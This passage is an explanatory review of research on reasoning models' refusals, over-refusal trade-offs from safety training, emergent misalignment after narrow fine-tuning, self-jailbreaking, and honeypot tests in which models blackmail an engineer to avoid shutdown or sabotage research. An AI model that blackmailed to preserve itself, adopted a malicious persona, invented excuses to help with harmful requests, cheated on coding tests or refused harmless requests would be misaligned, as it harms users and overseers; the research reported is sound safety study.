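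Continuation variance also measures only whether answers from the same shortened chain agree with one another. A chain that produces eight refusals when cut at 20% and eight compliant answers at full length scores zero both times. To partly fill this gap, Ri and colleagues had the models answer each request 32 times with the chain of thought on and 32 times with it off, and labelled the request by the majority in each setting. Depending on the model and request set, 70% to 97% of requests kept the same label.

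Where labels did change, thinking mostly affected how readily the model refused. Three of the models complied more often with both harmful and harmless requests when they thought first, while GPT-OSS-20B refused more of both. No model clearly improved on both sets. Forcing the models to think past their natural stopping point made little further difference.

The chains can look more thoughtful than these results suggest. Ri and colleagues had three other language models label each sentence in a sample of chains as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance, or neutral. Between 15% and 34% of the chains switched between refusal and compliance at least once. The researchers cut the chains just before and just after each switch and generated 100 final answers from each point. Between 71% and 92% of the switches had no statistically significant effect on the refusal rate. About three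 quarters of the switches occurred when at least 95% of the answers already had the same outcome.

Some of those changes may have had small, undetected effects, since 100 answers on each side would usually be too few to detect a rise from 50% to 60%. A change of side that doesn't affect the outcome can also be part of sound reasoning, as when a model raises an objection and correctly rejects it. When a change had a significant effect, it moved the refusal rate in the direction of the sentence's stance 87% to 98% of the time. These models can evidently act on considerations they write down, though they seldom do.

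### Keeping the chain and rewriting the answer

The other study, *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025, revised 2026), used the variation among a model's answers to the same request. The researchers collected 1,946 requests, some clearly harmful and some borderline. For this experiment they added 500 more borderline ones, because GPT-OSS-20B in particular refused so many of the originals. Each model wrote five chains of thought for every request and five final answers from each chain. An automated judge, which did not see the chains, scored the answers from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance.

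For each request, the researchers calculated the standard deviation of the scores over all 25 answers and the average standard deviation among the five answers that share a chain. Suppose a request has two chains, and all answers from the first score 0 and all answers from the second score 1. The standard deviation within each chain is 0, but the standard deviation over all the answers is 0.5, so the choice of chain accounts for all the variation. If the chain made no difference, the answers from a single chain would vary about as much as the whole set.

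| Model | Average compliance score | Standard deviation over all answers | Standard deviation with the chain fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Holding the chain fixed roughly halved the variation in the two DeepSeek models and almost eliminated it in GPT-OSS-20B. These averages exaggerate the chain's influence, because five answers are less likely than 25 to include a rare outcome, so the variation would drop somewhat even if the chain had no influence. If every answer independently had a 10% chance of complying, the average standard deviation would fall from about 0.28 to about 0.17, proportionally about the same drop as Qwen3-8B's.

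Chance can't explain the most striking cases, though. Every model had some requests where one chain almost always led to refusal and another almost always led to compliance. If each answer were a coin toss regardless of the chain, the probability that all five answers would agree in each of five sets would be about one in a million. For these requests, the outcome was not fixed before the model began to write.

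### Where in the chain the outcome forms

Yamaguchi and colleagues then randomly selected 32 of these requests for each of two models and resampled the chains sentence by sentence, generating ten completions from each point. Here the model could keep thinking and change course, whereas Ri and colleagues had made the models answer directly from a shortened chain.

In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the variation fell sharply near the start of the chain, often after a single sentence, while in GPT-OSS-20B it fell gradually over the whole chain. The researchers had selected the requests because the chain mattered, so this contrast doesn't describe how either model handles an ordinary request.

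The opening sentences that determined whether the Llama model refused often differed very little in meaning. For one request, two openings that both restated the task led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00, over 15 completions each. When the researchers gave the same two openings to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the scores were 1.00 and 0.13. DeepSeek had trained both models to imitate the chains of thought of the same larger model. They may have learned from it to associate certain openings with refusing, but the researchers didn't test the larger model.

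In such cases the chain of thought causes the refusal, but this hardly counts as thinking the request over. Both openings contain the same information about what the user wants, so a model that weighed the request should reach the same conclusion from either.

GPT-OSS-20B behaves more like a model that deliberates. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that imitation may teach a model the form of deliberation without its full function. OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B with reinforcement learning and the method described in *Deliberative alignment* (2024), which teaches a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. But GPT-OSS-20B is more than twice the size of the Llama model and comes from a different developer, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training.

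*Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* gives further evidence that openings matter. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) started one model's chain with the first 200 words of another model's reasoning about the same request. When those words came from the least safe of five DeepSeek models, the safest model's share of safe answers fell from 72.2% to 35.1%. Words from the safest model raised a seven-billion-weight model's share from 35.9% to 63.6%. The models largely followed the reasoning they were given, which supports Yamaguchi and colleagues' claim that the chain has a causal effect and Ri and colleagues' claim that models seldom revise their openings.

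Models can also settle on answers other than refusals before the chain ends. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, stopping models once their answer had settled shortened their chains by up to 55% with negligible loss of performance. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), agents choosing their next action typically committed to it about halfway through their reasoning, and later when the chain was long. Refusals seem to settle earlier, though the studies used different methods, so the comparison is rough. Refusals also don't always stay settled. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that in poorly aligned reasoning models, an internal signal of refusal drops sharply just as the chain ends.

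### Why both results can hold

The activations at the first thinking token depend only on the request and that token. If a model answers the same request 25 times and begins each chain with the same word, those activations are identical every time, so the probe makes the same prediction for all 25 attempts. It can predict which requests a model tends to refuse, but it can't explain why the model refuses a borderline request on one attempt and complies on the next, which is the difference Yamaguchi and colleagues measured.

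A probe can also score very well while missing all such cases. Suppose a model always refuses 30 of 100 requests, always complies with another 30, and decides the other 40 during the chain, with an even chance of refusing each. Suppose too that a probe ranks the first 60 perfectly and gives the other 40 the same middling score. Of all refusals, 60% come from the requests that the model always refuses, and 60% of compliant answers come from those it always accepts. The probe goes wrong only when it compares two borderline cases, which happens with probability $0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.16$, and even then it is right half the time by chance:

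$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - 0.16 \times 0.5 = 0.92$$

Its balanced accuracy would be 80%. Both figures fall within the ranges that Ri and colleagues report, yet in this example the chain determines the outcome of two requests in five. The true share is probably smaller for most of their models, because many requests kept their label when thinking was switched on, but the probe's score alone is not enough to determine it.

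The stability after 20% is also compatible with the other study, since the first sentence of a long chain falls within its first fifth. If a model's opening is random but everything after it is consistent with that opening, continuation variance will be very low from that point on. To tell whether the choice came before the chain, Ri and colleagues would have needed to compare the variation at 20% with the variation at 0%. Yamaguchi and colleagues made a similar comparison, between answers to the same request and answers from the same chain, and found that the chain often accounts for the difference.

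The results for GPT-OSS-20B are harder to reconcile, though rough arithmetic can do it. Its refusals formed gradually in one study and had mostly settled within the first 20% of the chain in the other. An average standard deviation of 0.045 would result if 9% of requests were refused half the time and the rest never varied. Even if those 9% still had a 50% chance of refusal after a fifth of the chain, they would add only about 0.08 to an average that Ri and colleagues put below 0.2. The two studies used different requests, so this shows only that the results could be compatible.

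Together, the studies suggest that these models decide whether to refuse most requests before or soon after they start thinking, and that on borderline requests their chain of thought does affect the decision, often through how it happens to begin. Ri and colleagues describe the thinking as largely a rationalisation after the fact, which seems too strong for borderline requests. Yamaguchi and colleagues' result does not establish that the models judge requests carefully. They also found that removing a refusal direction works less reliably in reasoning models than in ordinary chat models, which suggests that refusal depends on more of the network's processing, but not that the model is weighing reasons.

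### Does safety training add deliberation?

Several groups have tried to make reasoning models safer by training the reasoning itself. Ri and colleagues applied six such methods to each of their four models. Most train the model to imitate chains of thought that assess the risk of a request. Others also use preferences between responses, or reinforcement learning.

Refusals of harmless requests rose in 21 of the 24 combinations, though by less than a percentage point in two of them. No combination reduced both refusals of harmless requests and compliance with harmful ones. Ri and colleagues conclude that the methods move a model along a trade-off between the two errors without improving the trade-off.

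The paper's own figures suggest a more mixed conclusion. The table shows refusal rates before and after RAPO, which trains a model to match the amount of safety analysis in its chain of thought to the risk of the request.

| Model | Harmful requests refused, before | Harmless requests refused, before | Harmful requests refused, after | Harmless requests refused, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.1% | 6.0% | 65.3% | 35.0% |
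| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 29.4% | 21.2% | 82.3% | 49.9% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 52.7% | 38.5% | 44.6% | 53.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 73.5% | 44.9% | 56.0% | 67.5% |

Qwen3-8B became far more likely to refuse harmless requests, but the gap between its refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests also grew, from 7 percentage points to 30. Olmo-3-7B-Think's gap grew from 8 points to 32. Gaps tend to widen as rates move away from zero, but that doesn't fully explain the change. Before training, the odds that Olmo-3-7B-Think would refuse were about 1.5 times as high for a harmful request as for a harmless one, and afterwards about 4.7 times as high. The training seems to have made these two models more cautious and better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The other two models ended up refusing harmless requests more often than harmful ones. This may be partly because RAPO's designers built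 it for Qwen3's format, and Ri and colleagues had to adapt it for those two models.

The trained models' better discrimination apparently did not come from more deliberation. Ri and colleagues repeated their sentence-by-sentence analysis on these models. Training a model on its own chains left refusals as predictable from the first token as before and reduced how often a chain switched between refusal and compliance, including switches that affected the answer. Training on chains from another source lowered the first-token probe's AUROC by 0.11 on average, but the number of switches that affected the answer stayed roughly the same, with no consistent increase.

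Adding safety reminders to the chain as the model writes it, without any training, gave a similar result. One method begins every chain with a five-word sentence about thinking of safety first. In Olmo-3-7B-Think, this cut compliance with harmful requests from 70.6% to 30.7% but raised refusals of harmless ones from 21.2% to 49.1%. The chain also switched between favoring refusal and favoring compliance less than half as often. The opening sentence therefore had a large causal effect on refusal, but mainly by making the model more cautious about all requests.

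Models may think so little about safety because their training rewards ignore the chain. Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, measured how often a chain and its final answer conflict, for example when a model reasons its way towards helping with a harmful request and then refuses. The two conflicted on 23.6% of one set of harmful requests in an eight-billion-weight Llama distilled from a DeepSeek model, and never in GPT-OSS-20B. Harmful and harmless requests were also easier to tell apart from activations at the start of the answer than from those at the start of the chain. The researchers think that rewarding only the answer concentrates the model's judgement of harm there.

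That explanation fits the Llama model poorly. DeepSeek trained it to imitate a larger model, without reinforcement learning. When DeepSeek trained the larger model for safety, it scored the chain of thought as well as the answer. The conflicts may come from imperfect imitation. The agreement in GPT-OSS-20B also doesn't show that its thinking produced its refusals, because a chain of thought that only justified a decision already made would agree with the answer too.

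### What real deliberation would have to show

*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) also describes much safety reasoning as a "rubber stamp". Kim and Kumar examined four open models on 1,000 harmful requests and found that the chains rarely explored a harmful reading of the request. When a chain did become harmful, the answer tended to be harmful too. To address this, they reward the chain and the answer separately. On harmful requests, the chain is rewarded more for exploring the harmful reading, up to a limit, and the answer is rewarded more for being safe.

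A single score from 0 to 1 combined resistance to attacks with willingness to answer harmless requests. A model with 1.5 billion weights scored 0.930 after this training, compared with 0.892 when the reward depended only on the answer. The gain has two possible explanations. The model may have learned to consider a harmful reading and reject it, or it may have learned to write a safe answer regardless of what the chain contains, in which case the chain would matter less than before.

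Peng and colleagues offer the strongest counterexample to the pattern Ri and colleagues found. During reinforcement learning, they started some of the model's chains of thought with flawed reasoning, which leaned towards helping with harmful requests and towards refusing harmless ones. The model earned a high reward only if its final answer was good, so it had to recover from the bad start. The training updates excluded the inserted words, so the model was never rewarded for writing them.

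Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same data, this raised safety scores by an average of 12.3% on openly harmful requests and 21.0% on disguised ones. Helpfulness on harmless requests that sound risky also rose by 7.8%. The two DeepSeek models trained this way questioned their own reasoning more often, and the benefits appeared on requests with no inserted opening. The reward depended only on the final answer, so output-level training may be able to teach a model to revise its reasoning, provided the training includes chains that need revising. But counting moments of self-doubt does not show that they change the outcome, and most changes of side in Ri and colleagues' models did not change the outcome.

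A model can also improve without any deliberation. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) trains models to judge the request before they start to think. The trained models refused harmful requests at a high rate and refused relatively few harmless ones. To show that a method teaches deliberation, researchers therefore need to show that it reduces both kinds of error and that much of the improvement disappears when the chain of thought is switched off. If the improvement stays, the training has improved the model's judgement before the chain, as this method is meant to do.

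If a model deliberates, its chain of thought should also influence the decision through the reasons it contains. Rewording an opening sentence should rarely change the outcome, but adding a relevant fact about what the user intends should change it. Resampling could test both predictions. The model should also recover from a mistaken opening, whether it leans toward refusing or complying, and keep to a sound one. Both behaviours need testing because a model that had only learned to reverse its openings would correct the mistaken ones but also abandon the sound ones.

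All of these tests need borderline requests. When a request is obviously harmful or harmless, a good model can decide at once whether to refuse, and its first-token activations should predict the decision well. When a request could be read either way, those activations should predict the decision less well, and probes placed later in the chain should do better as the model works out which reading is right. Each model would have to answer each request many times, as in Yamaguchi and colleagues' experiment, because a single answer can't show whether different chains lead the model to the same decision.

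## Can training on narrow data change a model's general character?

Refusal training mostly changes how a model responds to requests that might be harmful, but some other training affects its behavior much more broadly. Betley and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, began giving malicious answers to everyday questions after they trained it to write insecure code.

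### The same code for a different reason

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that a model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code then praised dictators and recommended crimes.

A second language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment (roughly, how well it fits human values) and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which keeps gibberish out of the count. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions they had registered in advance. The 6% figure is probably the better guide to how far the change spread, because the researchers chose those questions before seeing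 the answers.

In a control experiment, the model trained on the same flawed code, but the user asked for it as material for a security course. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared, so the code alone can't explain the effect. Even when developers exclude the user's request from the training loss, the model still reads it, and in this experiment the request changed what the model learned from almost identical answers.

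The contrast may be weaker in smaller models. When Nadaf trained a version of Qwen2.5 with 14 billion weights on each dataset, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned after the insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after the educational version. The first training step moved the model slightly more toward misaligned answers with the insecure code, but this difference did not appear in its behaviour at the end of training.

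### What the answers imply about their author

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, offer an explanation. To predict text well, a model has to learn how people and fictional characters of many kinds would continue it. Later training refines the assistant, which is one of these learned characters, or personas. Each training example makes the assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that request.

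Bayes' rule gives a simple version of the idea. For a request $x$, an answer $y$ and a possible character $c$,

$$P(c \mid x,y) \propto P(y \mid x,c)\,P(c)$$

Suppose an assistant has a 2% chance of being malicious and is otherwise honest. When asked for ordinary code, a malicious assistant hides a flaw 60% of the time, and an honest one writes the same flaw by accident 1% of the time. A single flawed answer then raises the probability that the assistant is malicious from 2% to 55%. If the user asks for flawed code to use in a course, both kinds of assistant will supply it, so the probability stays at 2%. Networks don't literally do this calculation during training, but it shows how the effect of training on the same code can depend on what the user asked for.

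The account also covers stranger cases. Marks and colleagues describe a model that learned to use archaic bird names and then said that the United States has 38 states, as a nineteenth-century writer might. They are unsure how complete the account is, and in particular whether anything other than the assistant persona drives a model's behaviour.

### Looking for personas in the activations

If training changes which persona a model uses, the change should be visible in its activations. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for it in GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite a list of activations $x$ as

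$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i\,d_i$$

where each $d_i$ is a fixed direction, called a feature, $f_i$ is how strongly that feature is active, and $b$ is a constant. Training makes the sum as close to $x$ as possible while keeping almost all the $f_i$ at zero. Each token then has a short list of active features, and researchers can often work out what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most.

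The researchers first fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Each dataset produced broad misalignment, while correct advice did not. The same thing happened in a version of GPT-4o that had never received safety training, so emergent misalignment is more than the loss of earlier refusal training.

They then compared each feature's average activation before and after fine-tuning, on 44 questions that might bring out misaligned answers. They took the 1,000 features, out of about 2.1 million, whose activation had risen most, and tested each by steering. As Cox and colleagues did with their probes, they pushed the model's activations along the feature's direction or against it. Ten features had strong effects. The strongest was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Steering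 the original GPT-4o towards this feature produced misaligned answers, and steering the misaligned models away from it suppressed such answers. Several of the other features involved sarcasm.

The toxic persona feature was also an earlier warning sign than the model's answers. It became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the model still scored zero on the misalignment test. Measurable misalignment appeared when 25% of the examples were bad for health advice, and 75% for insecure code.

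Wang and colleagues also trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with reinforcement learning that rewarded inaccurate answers. It too became broadly misaligned, even though a reward is a single number and contains far less information than a written example. Before training, o3-mini often referred to its role as ChatGPT in its chain of thought. Afterwards, it sometimes adopted another role there, such as a "bad boy persona". These other roles appeared on substantially more prompts in models rewarded for inaccurate answers than in models rewarded for accurate ones.

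So training on answers had changed the written reasoning, as one would expect from the policy gradient. But the models mentioned these roles only sometimes, so someone reading the chains of thought would often have missed the change.

### Turning single features up and down

Steering has since produced similar results in openly available models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, which made 17% to 35% of their answers misaligned. They compared these with models fine-tuned on good advice about the same subjects, to cancel out changes caused by the subject itself, and selected 126 features to steer.

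One feature in Gemma 3 27B, normally active when a user tries to make the assistant "evil", raised the misalignment rate to 62% in a model trained on good advice, compared with the 35% that training on bad advice had produced. This was the largest effect in the study, and only a fifth of the selected features induced misalignment at all. Randomly chosen features almost never did, so disturbing a model's activations doesn't by itself explain the effect.

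Pushing a model away from a feature also reduced misalignment in many cases. Pushing Gemma 2 away from a feature linked to megalomaniacal declarations brought its misalignment rate close to 1% in all three subjects. Removing misalignment is better evidence of what the training changed than causing it, because a strong enough push toward a feature could make a model behave in ways unrelated to its training. However, pushing Gemma 2 and Qwen away from the features that most strongly caused misalignment did not reliably remove it, so fine-tuning probably worked through other features in those models.

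Training on bad advice also makes some of a model's internal features less active. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) examined these features in GPT-4o. The one that weakened most is normally active where the assistant's reply starts. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model the company tested, with almost no incoherent answers. But steering the original model away from features of this kind often did little to make it misaligned, so they seem to protect against misaligned behaviour without driving it.

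These features are part of the model's hidden computation. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* reports that a direction for a trait such as evil becomes active before the response begins and predicts which persona the model will adopt.

Nadaf tested whether emergent misalignment needs such a direction to develop. He gave Qwen2.5-14B identical text under two instructions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. Before any harmful fine-tuning, he used the differences in activations to define a small set of persona directions. Removing these from the activations throughout training on bad advice cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. When he added the persona directions to the original model, up to 45.4% of its answers were misaligned.

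But the removal also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself. It may have blocked everything the model would have learned from the narrow data, in which case the test doesn't show that the persona directions cause that learning to spread to other subjects.

### One persona or several?

In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on six kinds of bad data. They then gave each resulting model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which it resembled more. Only some of the models chose the misaligned one, though a model that had taken on a malicious persona might be expected to do so.

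Models trained on bad financial, medical or sports advice chose the misaligned description at least 96% of the time. Models trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice always chose the aligned one. Yet the models trained on bad security and legal advice were among the most harmful of the six. The worst of ten responses to each question was harmful 97% of the time for the security model and 92% of the time for the legal model.

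The same split appeared when a model had to identify which of two responses was its own. The insecure-code model chose its own response 97% of the time when that response was harmless, but 14% of the time when it was very harmful. Weckauff and colleagues call such models "inverted", and call models whose self-descriptions match their behaviour "coherent". In a preliminary analysis of activations, the directions for harmful behaviour and for self-assessment were nearly perpendicular in every model, so training could change one without much affecting the other.

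This result weakens the idea of a single evil persona, but it doesn't rule out a persona account. A character who hides flaws in code may also claim to be trustworthy, whereas one who openly recommends reckless investments has less to hide. Either way, developers can't rely on a model's description of itself to find out whether training has made it harmful.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) object that the change is too uneven to be a wholesale switch of character. They averaged the original model's activations over the bad training prompts and measured how far each test prompt lay from that average. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that harmfulness always fell as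 distance grew. The researchers averaged the answers in groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer that worked best, both of which make the correlation look stronger than it would be for single answers.

They then compared models fine-tuned on insecure code with ordinary models prompted to act evil. If fine-tuning simply installs an evil persona, the two should show similar patterns. The table gives the correlations between distance and harmfulness.

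| Source of the harmful behaviour | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Olmo-3.1-32B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on insecure code | −0.856 | −0.644 | −0.645 | −0.836 |
| Instruction to be evil | −0.079 | −0.280 | −0.663 | +0.693 |
| Eight evil answers in the prompt | +0.228 | −0.005 | +0.773 | +0.720 |

Only fine-tuning produced a strong negative correlation in all four models, and Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning differs fundamentally from prompting a persona. The difference is less clear in Olmo, which shows almost the same correlation after an instruction to be evil as after fine-tuning.

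Their other experiments are more convincing. When they rewrote bad medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, without changing the content, the misalignment rate fell by an average of 52.5%. The direction associated with misalignment also differed between datasets. In an Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, removing the model's own misalignment direction lowered the rate from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the direction taken from the insecure-code version raised it to 15.28%. The misalignment that spreads therefore depends on the form of the training examples as well as on how harmful they are.

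Vetter and colleagues found something similar with web documents about villains and domination. Training on lightly cleaned versions of the human-written documents produced little misalignment unless it also made the models incoherent. They also trained models on new questions and answers that a language model wrote using the same documents as inspiration. Up to 10.8% of those models' answers were misaligned, while the answers stayed mostly coherent. The researchers don't yet know whether the question-and-answer format or the machine-written style made the difference.

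### A switch or a new way of reasoning?

If fine-tuning mainly selects a persona that already exists, a little good data should be enough to select the original one again. Wang and colleagues tested this on a GPT-4o model that had been trained on insecure code. After they fine-tuned it on about 120 examples of secure code, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. A similar amount of correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced the figure to 0.5%. At the end of training, though, the model given health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one given secure code. The health advice had apparently suppressed the broad misalignment but left more of the habit of writing insecure code, much as fine-tuning in the counting experiments left an old ability under a wrapper.

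Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice and then on safe advice. Their model also seemed to recover quickly, after only 40 safe examples, and to resist being made misaligned again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and the model could become misaligned a second time. Wang and colleagues used a different model and different data, so their result may still hold, but the small number of examples needed for recovery is weaker evidence for a switch than it first appears.

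There is better evidence that the features needed for misalignment exist before the harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf found his persona directions in a chat model before that fine-tuning, and adding them was enough to produce misalignment. The directions could have come from pretraining or from the later training that made the model an assistant. Wang and colleagues trained their autoencoder on text from GPT-4o's pretraining data, which supports an earlier origin. But as Vetter and colleagues acknowledge, this method can detect existing features that become stronger or weaker, and would miss a new one that fine-tuning created.

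Emergent misalignment seems to change which learned characters the model draws on, and when, more than it gives the model a new way of reasoning. The change is deep in that it alters hidden computation across many subjects, but none of these experiments shows that the model has learned new steps for working out what to do.

### Good traits can spread too

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, a 2026 OpenAI paper by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, tested whether good behaviour generalises in the same way. The researchers had a language model write difficult conversations in twelve areas of life, including health, law and engineering. Each conversation called for one of fifteen traits, such as truthfulness or caution about irreversible harm, and came with criteria for a good response. These conversations made up 5% of one model's reinforcement learning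 data. The researchers trained a comparison model on the ordinary data alone, using the same amount of computation. The training rewarded good behaviour but did not teach the model the reasons for it.

The trained model did better on 44 of 53 tests of safety, honesty and usefulness. Its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant.

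In a stricter version, all the special conversations were about health. That model did better on 17 of 19 tests outside health. Its score for avoiding cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400, and its score for avoiding deception in the chain of thought rose from 0.595 to 0.663. On a test of general misalignment based on Betley and colleagues' work, the gain was small enough that it could be due to chance.

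The most informative control used the full set of conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions. It didn't significantly improve results on any of the ten tests the researchers checked, whereas rewarding the traits improved results on seven. The training material alone didn't determine what the model learned, which also depended on the reward here and on the user's reason for asking in the insecure-code experiment.

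Some of the gain may come from more frequent refusals, which rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the safety tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. Refusals can't explain all of it, because the trained model also did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only cases where neither model refused. The trained model might also have learned to recognise tests and behave well in them. On the 16 tests built from real use of OpenAI's products, the average gain was smaller, at 3.6 points, but the model still did better on 14.

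The good behaviour also seemed to last when OpenAI fine-tuned the model on bad medical advice. Its score on the test of general misalignment fell by 0.08, while the score of a version that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning fell by 0.36 after the same fine-tuning. However, any long period of reinforcement learning might have this effect, so the comparison doesn't show whether the good traits made the difference. The test also measures behaviour, so it doesn't show whether those traits depend on anything like the persona features.

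### Harmless practice that weakens refusals

Training a model on harmless data can also make it less safe. After some training on mathematics or programming, models help with harmful requests that they would previously have refused. Rao and colleagues observed a different pattern in emergent misalignment, where models give harmful answers to harmless questions but respond to harmful requests much as before.

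In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned eight models on grade-school mathematics problems with worked solutions. The share of harmful requests that the models helped with rose by about five percentage points on average, though it hardly changed for half of the models. Training on the same problems had almost no effect when the task only required copying out earlier information, so the subject and wording of the problems did not cause the rise.

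The style of the reasoning mattered more. The researchers had a language model rewrite a set of reasoning chains to take shortcuts, such as confirming a first guess without checking it. They also had it make a careful version of the same chains, with such shortcuts removed and about the same length. All eight models became more willing to help with harmful requests after training on the lazy chains, and seven of them ended up more willing than they did after training on the careful chains. Five models became safer after training on the careful chains than they were before this training. One became much less safe after training on either version, so lazy reasoning can't be the whole explanation.

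In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2026) tested open reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, most of them trained to reason using mathematics or code. The models gave unsafe answers to fewer than 5% of harmful requests before this training and to between 60% and 95% afterwards. Yong and Bach set a fairly low threshold for counting an answer as unsafe, so these figures may include some mildly harmful answers.

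In many of these cases, the model's chain of thought included an excuse that the user had not given, such as doing research or writing fiction, and the model then helped. More than 85% of the chains with such excuses also correctly described the request as harmful or illegal. When asked to classify the requests, three of the models labelled them unsafe 95% to 99% of the time. The models could still identify harmful requests but had become less likely to refuse them.

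The models didn't copy the excuses from their training data. One of them, s1.1, was trained on only 1,000 reasoning examples, and the researchers found none of the typical phrases there. In a seven-billion-parameter version of s1.1, the activations just before the reply lay much further along a direction linked to compliance than in the model it was trained from. A separate signal of how harmful the request seemed was weaker after a sentence containing an excuse. When the researchers strengthened that signal at that point, refusals returned.

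That intervention is good evidence that the hidden assessment of harm can affect the answer partway through a chain. The evidence that written excuses usually cause the failure is weaker, because excuses appeared in only about 20% to 60% of the unsafe responses, depending on the model. The other unsafe responses may come from the general rise in compliance. Ri and colleagues found that most refusals stayed the same when they compared the same models with and without a chain of thought. The results differ because the comparison here is with the models before they were trained to reason.

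Yong and Bach largely prevented the problem by adding as few as 50 examples of reasoning about safety to the training data for s1.1. The resulting model refused more than 95% of harmful requests on safety tests and kept its reasoning performance. Because the examples contained chains of thought as well as answers, the result doesn't show whether 50 plain refusals would have worked as well.

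## Does teaching reasons work better than teaching right answers?

A developer training a model to behave well can use examples that show only the right response, leaving the model to infer the principle, or examples that also explain why the response is right. In 2026 Anthropic reported that the explanations made a large difference.

### Good conduct, with and without an explanation

In 2025 Anthropic found that models from several companies, including its own Claude 4, sometimes behaved very badly in fictional scenarios where they acted as agents. In one, a model with access to company email learns that it is about to be shut down and that the man responsible is having an affair, and it can use the affair to blackmail him. Others tempt the model to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Researchers call such scenarios honeypots.

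Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to train this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of runs on average across the three kinds of honeypot. They first had Claude generate tens of thousands of similar scenarios, then kept about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens) in which the assistant did not misbehave. Fine-tuning on these lowered the rate only to 15%, although every example showed the right behaviour in a situation very similar to the test.

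The researchers then changed how they generated the responses by adding instructions to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before a conversation. The most effective instructions were to think carefully about the role of AI agents, be open about uncertainty and oppose deception. The researchers deleted these instructions before training, so that the model would learn to respond this way without them. They again kept only transcripts in which the assistant resisted. Training on the best set reduced the misalignment rate to about 3%, and repeating some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts per set gave similar results.

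Since the assistant resisted in both sets, the difference must be in the rest of the response. In a published example from the ordinary set, an assistant that assesses damaged boats declines to sabotage a rival system because this would compromise its integrity, but it spends most of its response on the practical situation. In an example from the better set, the assistant works through its obligations, objects that the metric used to judge it is unfair, and decides to raise this through proper channels. Both examples give a reason, so the experiment compared brief ethical reasoning with fuller reasoning and did not test responses with no ethical reasoning.

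"Reasoning" here means the explanation shown to the user. All of these datasets had extended thinking, Anthropic's name for the chain of thought, turned off, so this was output-level training on final answers that contained explanations. It can show how training on such answers affects a model's behaviour, but the examples did not teach the model how to write a private chain of thought.

### Advice on someone else's dilemma

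A model trained on scenarios so close to the test may learn to handle those scenarios and little else. Kutasov and colleagues therefore built a second dataset in which the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. In one conversation, a security architect for a power grid asks how much the grid's automated defences should do without human approval. Claude discusses what the decision depends on, suggests a tiered system, and declines to pick the threshold because that choice belongs to the people who run the grid.

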